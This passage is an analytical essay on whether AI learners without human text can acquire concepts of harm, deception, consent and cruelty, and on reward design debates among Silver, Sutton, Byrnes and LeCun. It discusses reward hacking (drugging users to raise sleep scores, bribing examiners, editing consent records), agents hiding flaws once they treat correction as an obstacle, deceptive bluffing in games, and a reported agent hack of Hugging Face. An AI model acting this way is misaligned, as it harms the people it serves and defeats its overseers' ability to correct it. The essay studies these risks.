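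Sometimes an image doesn't contain the information needed to tell two concepts apart. A photo of a man driving a borrowed car can be identical to one of him driving a stolen car. A vision network has to treat the two photos alike, while a language model given the words "he took it without asking" can group the second case with other thefts. A video might help if it included the owner's reaction.

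Different learners are more likely to arrive at the same concept of physical injury than of permission, because people bleed, limp and seek help in every culture. But principles about harm also cover damage to reputation, and words such as "cruel" evaluate an act as well as describe it. Two learners could agree on which acts cause injury and still disagree about whether a painful punishment is cruel.

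Many learners might converge on a concept of cruelty because they all need to predict how people react to it. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an AI that pursues human values has to build its own goals from such concepts, not just keep track of "quoted human concepts". The hospital's planner only kept track of them when it predicted complaints that had no effect on its reward.

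## Harm, honesty and consent without language

A learner without human text would need something different to acquire each of the concepts of harm, honesty and consent. Harm depends mostly on cause and effect and on how well people's lives go. Deception depends on what others believe, and lying also depends on language. Consent depends on a practice in which people can change what others are allowed to do.

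### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose that half of the people with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. The survival rate is 80 percent either way, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

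Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use this example to introduce a mathematical definition of harm. They start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The harm of an action a that led to outcome y is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)}

ā is a default action for comparison, such as giving no treatment. P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y*, given the actual action a and outcome y, and the sum runs over all values of y*. U measures how well off the person is. Swapping the two U terms gives the benefit of the action.

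If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected values for the two treatments are as follows.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Benefit: survives, but would have died untreated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Harm: dies, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Treatment 2 saves more people who would have died, but it also kills people who would have lived. An agent rewarded for each survivor has no reason to prefer either treatment. To prefer treatment 1, it has to subtract some multiple of the harm from its reward.

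Its designers could instead penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. That would work for these two treatments, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix is safe in general. Under mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only on what the agent does and what actually happens, there is some change in the environment after which maximising that objective can cause needless harm, even if the agent retrains.

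Caution is no substitute for avoiding harm either. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market and asks an AI assistant to manage it. An assistant that dislikes variable returns will shrink or cancel her investment, and will never choose a clever trade that would add a guaranteed $10. It treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them.

Records of past patients aren't enough to determine how much harm a treatment does, because no patient both receives the treatment and goes without it. The agent also has to know something about how each treatment works, for instance that the second contains a poison. The proof that general agents contain world models doesn't guarantee this knowledge, since it only covers how likely each outcome is, and the two treatments have the same survival rate. But this knowledge doesn't require language, so a world-model agent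 that had learned enough about bodies and drugs could work out this part of harm by itself.

### Worse off than what?

The definition requires a measure of welfare, U, but does not provide one. U describes the patient's preferences, which may be unrelated to the agent's reward. A learner could estimate these preferences from people's choices and reactions, but it would need a reason to track them.

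The default action is harder to learn. Suppose a doctor fails to treat a patient, who dies. If the default is no treatment, the doctor did no harm, because the doctor took the default action. If the default is treatment 1, which the clinical guidelines require, the harm is 0.6, the chance that it would have cured the patient. A passing stranger who also leaves the patient untreated has done the same thing physically, but the natural default for a stranger is to do nothing.

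Choosing the comparison therefore takes some knowledge of who owes what to whom. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it, and they regard the freedom to choose as an advantage of their definition. A later paper, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), shows that researchers can estimate from an AI's behaviour how much harm it believes its decisions cause. But the method assumes that the experiment already records a measure of welfare, and somebody still has to choose the baseline decision.

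Even with both inputs, the answer can remain open. In one case that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a better thief, Eve, from stealing all $2 he has. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The same causal model fits both cases, with Bob's welfare at 2 if neither woman acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve acts instead.

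Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't. Richens and colleagues reproduce these verdicts with two different calculations. For the theft, they ignore Alice's effect on Eve and get a harm of 2 − 1 = 1. For the shooting, they include that effect, because stopping Eve was Alice's reason for firing, and get a harm of 0. The causal model doesn't determine which calculation to use.

A learner without text might more easily acquire a simpler concept of harm. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman counts an action as harmful if it causes pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Many of these are visible in how people look and move. But as Richens and colleagues point out, stealing half of somebody's lottery winnings would not be harmful under this definition, because being left with half a jackpot is not a bad state to be in.

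### Deception without words

A weak fighter who stands firm to look strong is deceiving an opponent without saying anything. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) turns this into a small game, using definitions that Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed for causal models of games.

One player is strong with probability 0.9 and must defend or retreat. It earns 2 if the other player doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The other player can't observe its strength and wants to attack only a weak opponent. The first player does best by always defending. The other player then doesn't attack, because the first is probably strong. When the first player is weak, this bluff earns it 2, while retreating would reveal its weakness and earn only 1.

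Under the definition, a player believes something if it acts as though it had observed this to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the opposite. Deception has three conditions:

1. The deceiver intentionally causes the other player's decision.
2. The other player has a false belief.
3. The deceiver doesn't share that belief.

The weak player meets all three conditions. To test its intention, suppose the opponent were certain not to attack. The weak player would then retreat and earn 3, so preventing an attack must be its reason for defending.

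Because the definition refers only to behaviour, it applies to agents without language. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of training agents not to deceive in this sense. One removes the agent's influence on the other player during training. The other, called shielding, checks each improved strategy and rejects it if it is deceptive. Both produced honest play in the war game. In a second game, the agent could get a reward only by influencing the other player's guess at a number, and misleading that player sometimes brought a larger reward than helping. When its influence was removed during training, the agent learned nothing, but with shielding it learned to report the number honestly.

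The researchers wrote the definition of deception into the program that checked the agent's strategies, specified which false belief it should look for, and had it go through every possible situation. The agent only had to find a strategy that passed, which doesn't mean that it acquired a concept of deception. Both games also last a single step, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept.

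The behavioural definition also differs from Anthropic's standard on some white lies. Suppose a nurse falsely tells a dying man that his lost dog is safe, and he would make the same decisions whatever she told him. By this definition he has no belief about the dog, so she hasn't deceived him, but Claude's constitution would still rule out the lie.

### Lying needs a language

Standing firm in the war game is evidence of strength, as a deep growl might be, but it doesn't assert anything. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines deception in terms of signals that systematically create false beliefs and change what the receiver does in the sender's favour. It contrasts this with an older definition, on which a deceiver puts forward a false proposition. Only the older definition requires signals with a meaning that can be true or false.

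Lying and creating false beliefs don't always go together. A bad liar whom nobody believes has still lied, although he hasn't created a false belief. A driver who scratched your car yesterday and says "I haven't touched your car today" creates a false belief with a true sentence. An actor on stage says false things without lying or creating false beliefs. A learner whose only concept was "don't create false beliefs" would judge the driver and the actor as most people do, but it would see nothing wrong with what the bad liar did.

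To recognise a lie, an agent would need to know that the speaker's words have a fixed meaning and that he is vouching for them in this setting. The language needn't be human. Agents that had developed their own signal for "food here" could lie by giving it when there was no food, provided it still meant "food here". A principle that requires sincere assertion would refer to something in the behaviour of such a group, but not in that of a lone robot that only moves boxes.

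### Where will the boy look for his toy?

Even the simpler rule against creating false beliefs requires a learner to understand that people can believe things that are not true. Some of the best evidence about whether people can do this without much language comes from deaf people in Nicaragua. Nicaraguan Sign Language is young, and some adults who use it learned only an early, rudimentary form as children.

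*Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) tested adult and adolescent signers with a task that needs few words. As Scientific American describes it, a series of pictures shows two boys putting a toy under a bed. One leaves, and the other moves the toy. The signer then chooses the last picture, in which the boy who left looks either under the bed or in the new place. Signers with a richer language, which included signs for "know" and "think", were more likely to choose the bed.

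Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed also improved at the task. This is better evidence than comparing groups once, because the same people changed. But people who spend more time with other signers might gain both vocabulary and experience of how other people think, so language may not be the only cause.

*False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports on deaf adults who had almost no contact with any language and communicated with gestures of their own. They could work out what somebody else could see, but even after more than 25 years of living among other people, they showed limited understanding of false beliefs.

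If people with human brains and decades of social life find it hard to work out what others believe without language, we shouldn't expect a system to learn this easily from silent video. The commercial video generators that showed people acting on facts they didn't know made the same kind of mistake. But an artificial agent that plays thousands of games with hidden information may have a stronger incentive to learn than these adults did, because it loses points whenever it misjudges what its opponent believes. The findings from Nicaragua suggest that watching people may not be enough, but they don't show whether competing with people would be.

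### An operation on a bunion

Consent changes what others may do without changing the physical act. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote that it turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". A guest's footsteps in the hall are the same as a burglar's, but when the host says "come in", her words create a permission that didn't exist before.

Consent is different from wanting something. You might want a friend to visit but not have invited him, or agree to an injection you dread. Consent is also different from compliance. The legal theorist Peter Westen distinguishes "factual consent", which is going along with what somebody proposes, from consent that makes their conduct permissible. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint prefers losing it to being shot, but his compliance doesn't make the robbery permissible.

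A learner could represent permission as a hidden fact about a situation that a nod makes true and a shake of the head makes false. To match the human concept, the learner would also have to track who gave permission, to whom and for what, and know when a "yes" doesn't count. Most philosophers and lawyers hold that consent must be free, competent and informed, so threats, incapacity and fraud invalidate it.

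Most people don't accept the last part. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers described cases where someone gets a "yes" by lying about a fact they know would have changed the answer. American participants rated from 0 to 100 how fully the victim had consented.

| Who lies, and about what | Average consent rating |
|---|---|
| Police officers, about what they are searching for | 82 |
| A man, to a woman who refuses to sleep with married men | 77 |
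| A seller, about termites in a house | 73 |
| A researcher, about the purpose of a study | 73 |
| A surgeon, about whether insurance covers an operation | 67 |

The participants still gave the married man's behaviour an average of 85 out of 100 for wrongness. When a man in a similar story got a woman's agreement by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret, the consent rating was 31, compared with 76 for lying about being married. Participants also saw much less consent when the man got her very drunk than when he lied.

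Participants may have meant only that the victim had said yes. To check, Sommers used a story about a patient having ankle surgery. She has said she wants a bunion on her other foot fixed only if her insurance will pay, and the surgeon knows it won't. In one version she refuses the bunion surgery, and in the other the surgeon lies about the insurance and she agrees. In both, the surgeon fixes the bunion while she is under anaesthetic.

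The average consent rating was 8 when the patient refused and 42 when she was deceived. Participants also thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating than the one who ignored a refusal, so the patient's "yes" had some moral weight for them. But when they voted as jurors, 60 percent said the surgeon who lied had committed battery, against 69 percent for the surgeon who ignored a refusal. That difference could easily be due to chance.

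These results make it harder for a principle to rely on a single shared human concept of consent. Ordinary people and lawyers mostly agree on what consent is, but they disagree about whether consent obtained by fraud counts. A language model has probably learned both versions from text and can be told which to use. Anthropic's definition of deception avoids the problem by specifying that the person would not consent if they understood what was happening.

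A learner that relied on people's reactions could overlook deception. Sommers suspects that victims of fraud often don't complain because they believe they gave valid consent. If so, a hospital robot that learned to predict complaints would group many deceived patients with those who had agreed knowing all the facts.

People see less consent when a lie concerns the essence of an act than when it concerns only the terms, but this finding leaves open what counts as essential. A follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023), looked for a way to measure this without asking about consent. A linguistic test based on whether somebody did one thing "by" doing another predicted judgements of consent, but a test based on what the person was "basically doing" did not. So a learner may also have to divide up actions as people do, and video footage shows no obvious boundary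 between having an operation and having an operation that insurance covers.

### Whether an outsider can learn "cruel"

Calling an act "cruel" both describes and condemns it. The philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts thick, unlike thin ones such as "wrong", which evaluate an act without describing it much. He and John McDowell argued that nobody can reliably apply a thick concept to new cases without grasping its evaluative point, which is why the people who use it care about the distinction.

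The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls McDowell's version the disentangling argument. If the description in "cruel" could be separated from the condemnation, an outsider could learn the description alone and predict every correct use of the word. McDowell doubted that this is possible. Locking somebody out in the snow, reading a child's diary aloud and making a patient wait for test results can each be cruel or innocent, and they have little in common physically. Only someone who understands what people object to can see what the cruel cases have in common.

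One reply is that the descriptive part of the concept can be separated from the evaluation. Cruelty might mean deliberately causing suffering out of indifference or pleasure, and condemning it would be a separate attitude. An outsider could then follow the concept by working out who suffers and why. Defenders of McDowell answer that such definitions usually need a qualification such as "needless" suffering, which is itself evaluative.

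Another reply is that the argument would apply to far too many words. No list of shapes and materials picks out all chairs, even though calling something a chair involves no moral evaluation, and image networks still learn to recognise chairs from examples. A learner might likewise be able to pick up the pattern in cruel acts, even though nobody can write down what they have in common.

The cases of theft and mercy killing differ in Alice's motives, and anyone can describe that difference without making a value judgment. A causal model that leaves out her motives fits both cases even though people judge them differently, which is why they seem at first to support McDowell. A learner could represent the difference in motive, but it would still need a reason to treat motive as relevant to harm here, when it might not be in a car accident.

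Williams also allowed that an outsider can grasp the point of a concept without sharing it. An anthropologist can learn to predict which acts a community will call blasphemous by imagining its point of view, without holding its beliefs. A language model is at least as well placed to do this, because its training text describes the acts, people's reactions to them and their arguments about borderline cases. If Williams and McDowell are right, a model that applies "cruel" well to new cases must represent what people object to, but like the anthropologist, it might not share their objections.

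The dispute affects what a learner without text would need in order to apply "cruel" to new cases. If McDowell is right, no amount of information about movements and injuries would be enough, and the learner would first have to model what people care about. If his critics are right, enough varied examples would do, but somebody would still have to label them, because the learner's reward and camera images might not group cruel acts together.

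Thick concepts also vary between cultures, so different learners are less likely to arrive at them independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, societies may understand courage so differently that they have distinct concepts of it, and some may have no such concept. "Chaste" makes sense only within a particular sexual morality, so a learner could have an excellent model of human bodies and never form that category.

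### Infants, monkeys and fruit flies

If infants make moral distinctions before they can talk, at least some of those distinctions don't depend on language. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants who had watched a character struggle to climb a hill preferred a character who helped it up over one who pushed it down. Their study became the most widely cited demonstration that infants evaluate others' behaviour.

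The original laboratory and at least one independent laboratory reproduced the hill experiment's finding that infants prefer helpers to hinderers, but three other attempts failed. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a large study across many laboratories, then found evidence against this preference in the hill experiment. The effect may be weaker than the early studies suggested, appear later in development, or not exist. This removes the best-known evidence that infants make moral evaluations before they have language, though other experiments might still show that they do.

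Even a strong preference in infants would carry over poorly to artificial agents. Infants inherit brains that evolved in social groups, and from birth they depend on people who help them. A network that starts with random parameters has neither advantage.

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused cucumber after another monkey had received a grape for the same task. The monkeys may have been responding to unfairness, or they may simply have been disappointed, since a monkey that sees grapes may expect one. A reward-trained agent that compared its reward with what it expected would behave the same way without representing how others were treated.

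Researchers also disagree about how much an animal must do to count as following a norm. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes compliance with a norm, enforcement of it, and commentary, in which people say whether behaviour is appropriate. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses whether compliance and enforcement would be enough to make chimpanzees normative agents. If socially learned compliance alone were enough, fruit flies might qualify. Female flies that watch others mate come to prefer males of the same colour as those they saw mating, and these preferences spread and become local traditions.

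Enforcing a norm doesn't require a concept of wrongdoing either. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much of enforcement rests on simple processes. Familiar behaviour makes people and animals feel good and unexpected behaviour makes them feel bad, so they are friendlier to those who act normally than to those who don't. A group could maintain a norm this way even if none of its members could distinguish a harmful act from an unusual one.

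### A taboo on pink berries

Artificial agents can learn norms through punishment, and researchers can then test what they learned. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained groups of eight agents to collect berries in a simple two-dimensional world (*Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, 2021). The agents started with no knowledge and received only pixels and rewards.

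Each berry was worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 time steps, when it reduced the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay made it very hard for an agent to discover what had poisoned it. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which took 20 points from the agent that fired it and 35 from the agent it hit.

In some groups, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, and the others could see the change but it could not. Punishing an agent that had changed colour earned a net 15 points. In a third set of groups, a harmless green berry was taboo as well.

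The agents learned to avoid the poisonous pink berries only when there was a taboo, and only after they had become good at punishing marked agents. Agents in groups that also had a pointless taboo on green berries spent less time poisoned and, in the middle of training, earned more overall. Köster and colleagues explain that punishing works the same way for every rule, so the extra violations gave the agents more practice at it.

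Agents from groups with a taboo still avoided pink berries when tested alone in a room with one berry, where nobody could punish them. So they had learned something more general than "avoid pink berries when watched".

The agents still hadn't learned a concept of harm. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, explains that the important rule and the silly one are equivalent to an agent until it works out how the poison acts. An agent that had learned to avoid pink and green berries would presumably still eat a new kind of poisonous berry.

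The punishers came closest to a concept of wrongdoing, since they treated all rule-breakers alike. But they were responding to a change of colour, and the researchers had built in both that change and the reward for punishing it. The researchers also chose which berries were taboo, and they acknowledge that they haven't shown how such norms arise. A taboo on moving patients without their consent would also need rule-breakers to be marked from outside.

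The agents also probably did not value the rules. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who follow a norm to avoid punishment from those who endorse it for its own sake, and proposes measuring the difference by how much compliance depends on outside rewards. The agents in the empty room were no longer learning, so their avoidance might have been only a habit. If punishment stopped while training continued, they would have an incentive to eat green berries again. They might well eat pink ones too, since no group learned to avoid the poison without punishment.

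Agents can also learn what a norm forbids without being punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents watched experienced agents and inferred which rules would explain their behaviour. Newcomers learned the rules quickly, and groups that started with no shared rules sometimes settled on some. Inferring a rule is closer to having a norm in mind than avoiding a colour is. However, the agents were built to comply with the norms they inferred, so the study doesn't show what would motivate agents that weren't.

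An agent can also infer a rule without grasping the concept behind it. If it watched a careful hospital, it might infer that nobody operates without a signed consent form. It would then accept a form from a patient whose surgeon had lied about the operation, or who had been too heavily sedated to read it.

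## Connecting written words to a non-linguistic agent's concepts

Suppose that the hospital's care robot has learned to distinguish patients who agreed to be moved from those who didn't, because the difference helps it predict complaints. The hospital now adopts a written principle, "Don't move patients without their consent". The robot can't read it, and nothing in its training connects the word "consent" to that distinction.

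Engineers could translate the principle into a reward that a program calculates, or have the robot work out what people value by watching them. They could use labelled examples to find the right category inside the robot's network. They could also add language by training the robot on words and actions together, or by having a language model judge the robot's actions.

### A box in the patient's record

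A reward function takes data about a situation and returns a number. To express the principle this way, a programmer has to pick something the program can check, such as a "consent given" box in the patient's electronic record, and subtract reward when the robot moves a patient whose box is empty. The robot then learns to rely on the box, so it will move a patient whose surgeon ticked it by mistake. If the robot can edit the records, it may learn to tick boxes itself.

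In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects the old problem of code not capturing what its programmer meant to return with future reward-trained agents. A language model that judges replies by a written principle can partly infer what the principle's writers meant. But a reward function written in code, such as Python, shapes an agent by what the code computes, regardless of what the programmer intended. One of his examples is a program that learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing.

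Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a more flexible kind of reward, which they call "grounded" because it measures the consequences of an agent's actions. Chatbot developers often reward answers that a person rates as good before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton argue that this limits an agent to what its raters understand, because the agent can't discover a strategy that they underrate. For example, somebody who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who only approves the recipe does not.

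No single measurement captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose calculating the reward with a separate neural network. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and selects or combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user writes "help me learn Spanish", it might return their exam results. The agent maximises the chosen measurements, while the system uses the user's feedback to adjust the network so that later feedback improves. They call this bi-level optimisation. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of learning.

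The reward network is the part of this design that interprets words, so it has to connect "fitness" with heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton don't explain how it would learn to do so. If it learns through pretraining on human text, the design's concepts come from a language model.

Silver and Sutton also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was distressing people and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward by trial and error. For instance, they could change a paperclip factory's reward when it began to worry them, long before it used up the Earth's resources. Real-world experiments also take time, which would slow down any AI that was improving itself. Silver and Sutton concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

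### Byrnes against Silver and Sutton

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes looks for ways an agent could score well on the proposed measurements without doing what the user wanted. It could increase recorded sleep by drugging the user. An agent given five years to raise a Spanish score could bribe or threaten the examiner.

Adjusting the mixture of measurements doesn't help if every mixture has such a flaw. Byrnes imagines a "good" button and a "bad" button that set the weights on 100 measurements, and he calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". If the feedback itself is the ultimate reward, the agent can score well by pressuring whoever presses the buttons.

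Silver's best answer, from a podcast that Byrnes quotes, is that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being, and which understood people's signs of distress, would change course as soon as its paperclips started to upset people. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs much more research. Byrnes replies that the agent could also score well by forcing people to show fewer signs of distress.

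Much of the disagreement is about timing. Engineers already fix bad rewards by watching what an agent does, switching it off and changing the code. Byrnes expects this to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But he thinks it will fail suddenly once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, because the agent will then have a reason to hide the problem. Silver and Sutton's approach depends on corrections producing a good enough reward before then, and they don't argue that this will happen. Byrnes supports his claim that every mixture is dangerous with examples, not a proof, and he also thinks a safe reward function probably exists.

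Silver has since offered another reply in *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, suggesting that developers can run agents in simulation and see what behaviour emerges. An associate who pressed him about safety came to believe that his approach might produce better-aligned AI because it depends less on learning from human behaviour. Learning less from human behaviour would avoid copying human vices, but it would also give up the main source of human concepts. Simulation should expose an agent that misbehaves openly, but it is less informative about an agent that can tell a simulated ward from a real one.

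Sutton questions the goal itself. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation" to a common purpose for people and AI. Even so, an agent that cooperates with a hospital has to know what the hospital counts as breaking the agreement.

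The proposal now has substantial funding. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's new company raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round and aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun wants to put the safeguards into the agent's planning. His *World Models* (2026) describes an agent that uses a world model to search for a sequence of actions to achieve its task. "Guardrail objectives" penalize plans that break a safety constraint. He advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of this kind of planning, except when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

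The design is attractive for anyone who wants an agent to follow a written principle, because developers could add a guardrail without retraining the whole agent, and it would apply to each plan before the agent acted. LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) presents such systems as safe by design, in contrast to systems made safe by fine-tuning.

But a consent guardrail has to be a function that assigns a high cost to predicted situations where consent is missing, and somebody has to write or train it. LeCun's fullest account of such built-in objectives is a 2022 paper, which Byrnes quotes at length in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper describes a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that measures the agent's discomfort. A low battery or a person in pain might raise it, and joy in nearby people might lower it. The function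 that computes this cost must never change, so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. A separate component, the critic, learns to forecast future costs.

The paper doesn't explain how to detect joy or pain, so Byrnes supplies one possible method. People rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby people are experiencing joy and whether anyone is in pain. A neural network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. The developers then freeze this network and build it into the intrinsic cost.

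An agent could get an excellent score from that network by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin, so that they constantly thanked it. Byrnes says the frozen network may wrongly score scenes unlike the frames people rated, and the critic may wrongly score plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Searching for the best plan makes both errors more likely to matter, as it did with "schmonesty". An agent that scored well by watching films of happy people might find that certain odd textures scored even better, and play them on a loop.

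In LeCun's design, the cost depends on the agent's internal representation of the situation, not directly on the camera image. Odd textures should then be less of a problem if the agent already has a good category for joy. But the world model keeps learning while the cost stays fixed, so if the representation of joy shifts, the cost may start responding to something else. Freezing the representation would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't form new concepts.

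The best argument for LeCun's position is that people also have built-in drives, and many people are kind. Byrnes agrees that this shows a solution is possible. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and norm-following with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Byrnes could accept that description, since he objects that the code may specify something its author doesn't want. Stronger containment would limit the damage, but it wouldn't supply the missing function. LeCun's company AMI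 Labs has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University (2026).

### Why Alice didn't go to the bakery

Nobody has to write down a reward if the agent can infer it from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the input is a record of somebody's behaviour and the output is an estimate of the rewards that person seems to be pursuing. If ζ is the behaviour and R a possible set of rewards, the observer calculates

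P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

An observer inferring what a person wants favours rewards that would make the person's behaviour likely. In judging what is likely, it usually assumes that the person knows how the world works. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the person plans with a simpler picture of the world. For example, someone who has never noticed bike lanes may stand in one, and the observer may conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

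In the main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building she doesn't know is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer infers that she prefers it.

The remedy is to infer her picture of the world, T̃, together with her rewards:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

This can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that Alice chooses the place she prefers 95 percent of the time when she thinks she can reach both. The observer starts with no view about her preference and sees three trips in different parts of town. On one, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. If the observer assumes she knows every route, it gives a 5 percent probability that she prefers the bakery. If it allows a 50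 percent chance that she doesn't know about the unlocked buildings, the probability is 91 percent.

Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by ignoring the person's picture:

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖

The discount γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and R_max is the largest reward available in a single step. The last term measures the mismatch by adding up the differences between the true probability of each outcome and its probability in the person's picture, for the situation and action that make the total largest.

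With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the bound is 0.9 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. The total return cannot exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent could lose almost everything. Yet the mismatch is small, the same as Alice would have if she thought a door opened 90 percent of the time when it opened 95 percent. With a discount of 0.5, the same mismatch allows a loss of at most 0.2 out of a possible 2, so the potential loss is greatest for agents that plan far ahead. The bound describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

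To test whether such errors occur in practice, Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through three small grids towards a pink or a yellow goal. Large blue blocks stood in the way, some with pale squares, called notches, that people could walk through. Some simulated people used the notches, and others treated each block as solid. One person who overlooked the notches preferred the pink goal but could reach it in only one of the three grids. The standard method confidently inferred that this person preferred yellow. The method that also inferred how the person pictured the grid got the preference right. When people used the notches, it did as well as the standard method.

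The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 human participants and asked which goal each person preferred.

| Person in the grid | Preferred goal | Participants who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Uses notches | Pink | 99% |
| Uses notches | Yellow | 98% |
| Overlooks notches | Pink | 70% |
| Overlooks notches | Yellow | 98% |

The participants' average answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the method that infers people's pictures, and at 0.757 with those of the standard method. Both figures come from only four averages, so they are weak evidence on their own. The instructions had also told participants that people might overlook notches and always headed for their preferred goal if it seemed accessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation when somebody suggests it, but not that they would think of it themselves. Even with the hint, 30 percent of participants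 got the hard case wrong.

The same mistake could easily happen on the ward. A patient who accepts a sedative because she thinks it is a painkiller hasn't agreed to sedation, but a robot that assumes she knows what it is will infer that she doesn't mind being sedated. To avoid this, the robot has to consider that she may be mistaken. Rane and colleagues built that possibility into their program as a single yes-or-no question about notches, and they say that real situations have countless more features. A robot with no concept of insurance can't consider that a patient may be wrong about what her insurance covers.

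This method also estimates what people want, which can differ from what they have consented to. A robot that correctly inferred a patient's fear of an operation might refuse to take her to the operating theatre, even though she had agreed to go.

### Harm behind a curtain

If the robot already has a category for consent, engineers could try to find it and attach the word to it. They would label recordings of patients as "consent" or "no consent" and train a probe on the robot's activations, much as researchers looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero. They could then build the resulting detector into the robot's reward or use it to veto the robot's plans.

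No probe can find a distinction that the network doesn't make. In their later paper, Rane and colleagues cite a self-driving Uber that killed a jaywalking pedestrian, and they attribute the death to the car's lack of a concept of jaywalking. More labels for its existing concepts would not have helped.

The opposite problem is that too many of a network's categories may fit the labels. Suppose it distinguishes 100 kinds of situation, and people label 60 of them as inside or outside a category. Each of the other 40 could be in or out, so 2⁴⁰ groupings, about a trillion, agree with every label. This is Quine's "gavagai" problem again. If learners tend to form the same few natural concepts, as the work on natural latents suggests, most of these groupings aren't serious candidates.

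That doesn't help when two candidate concepts are equally natural. People can only label the harms they notice, so their labels fit both "harm" and "harm that somebody sees".

| What the robot does | Label | Is it harm? | Is it harm that somebody sees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruises a patient in front of a nurse | Harm | Yes | Yes |
| Moves a patient gently | No harm | No | No |
| Bruises a patient behind a curtain, and nobody finds out | No harm | Yes | No |

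If the labelled recordings include only the first two kinds of case, the labels fit both concepts equally well. If they include the third, "harm that somebody sees" fits better, because the labeller made a mistake. Collecting more labels in the same way will only add evidence for the wrong concept.

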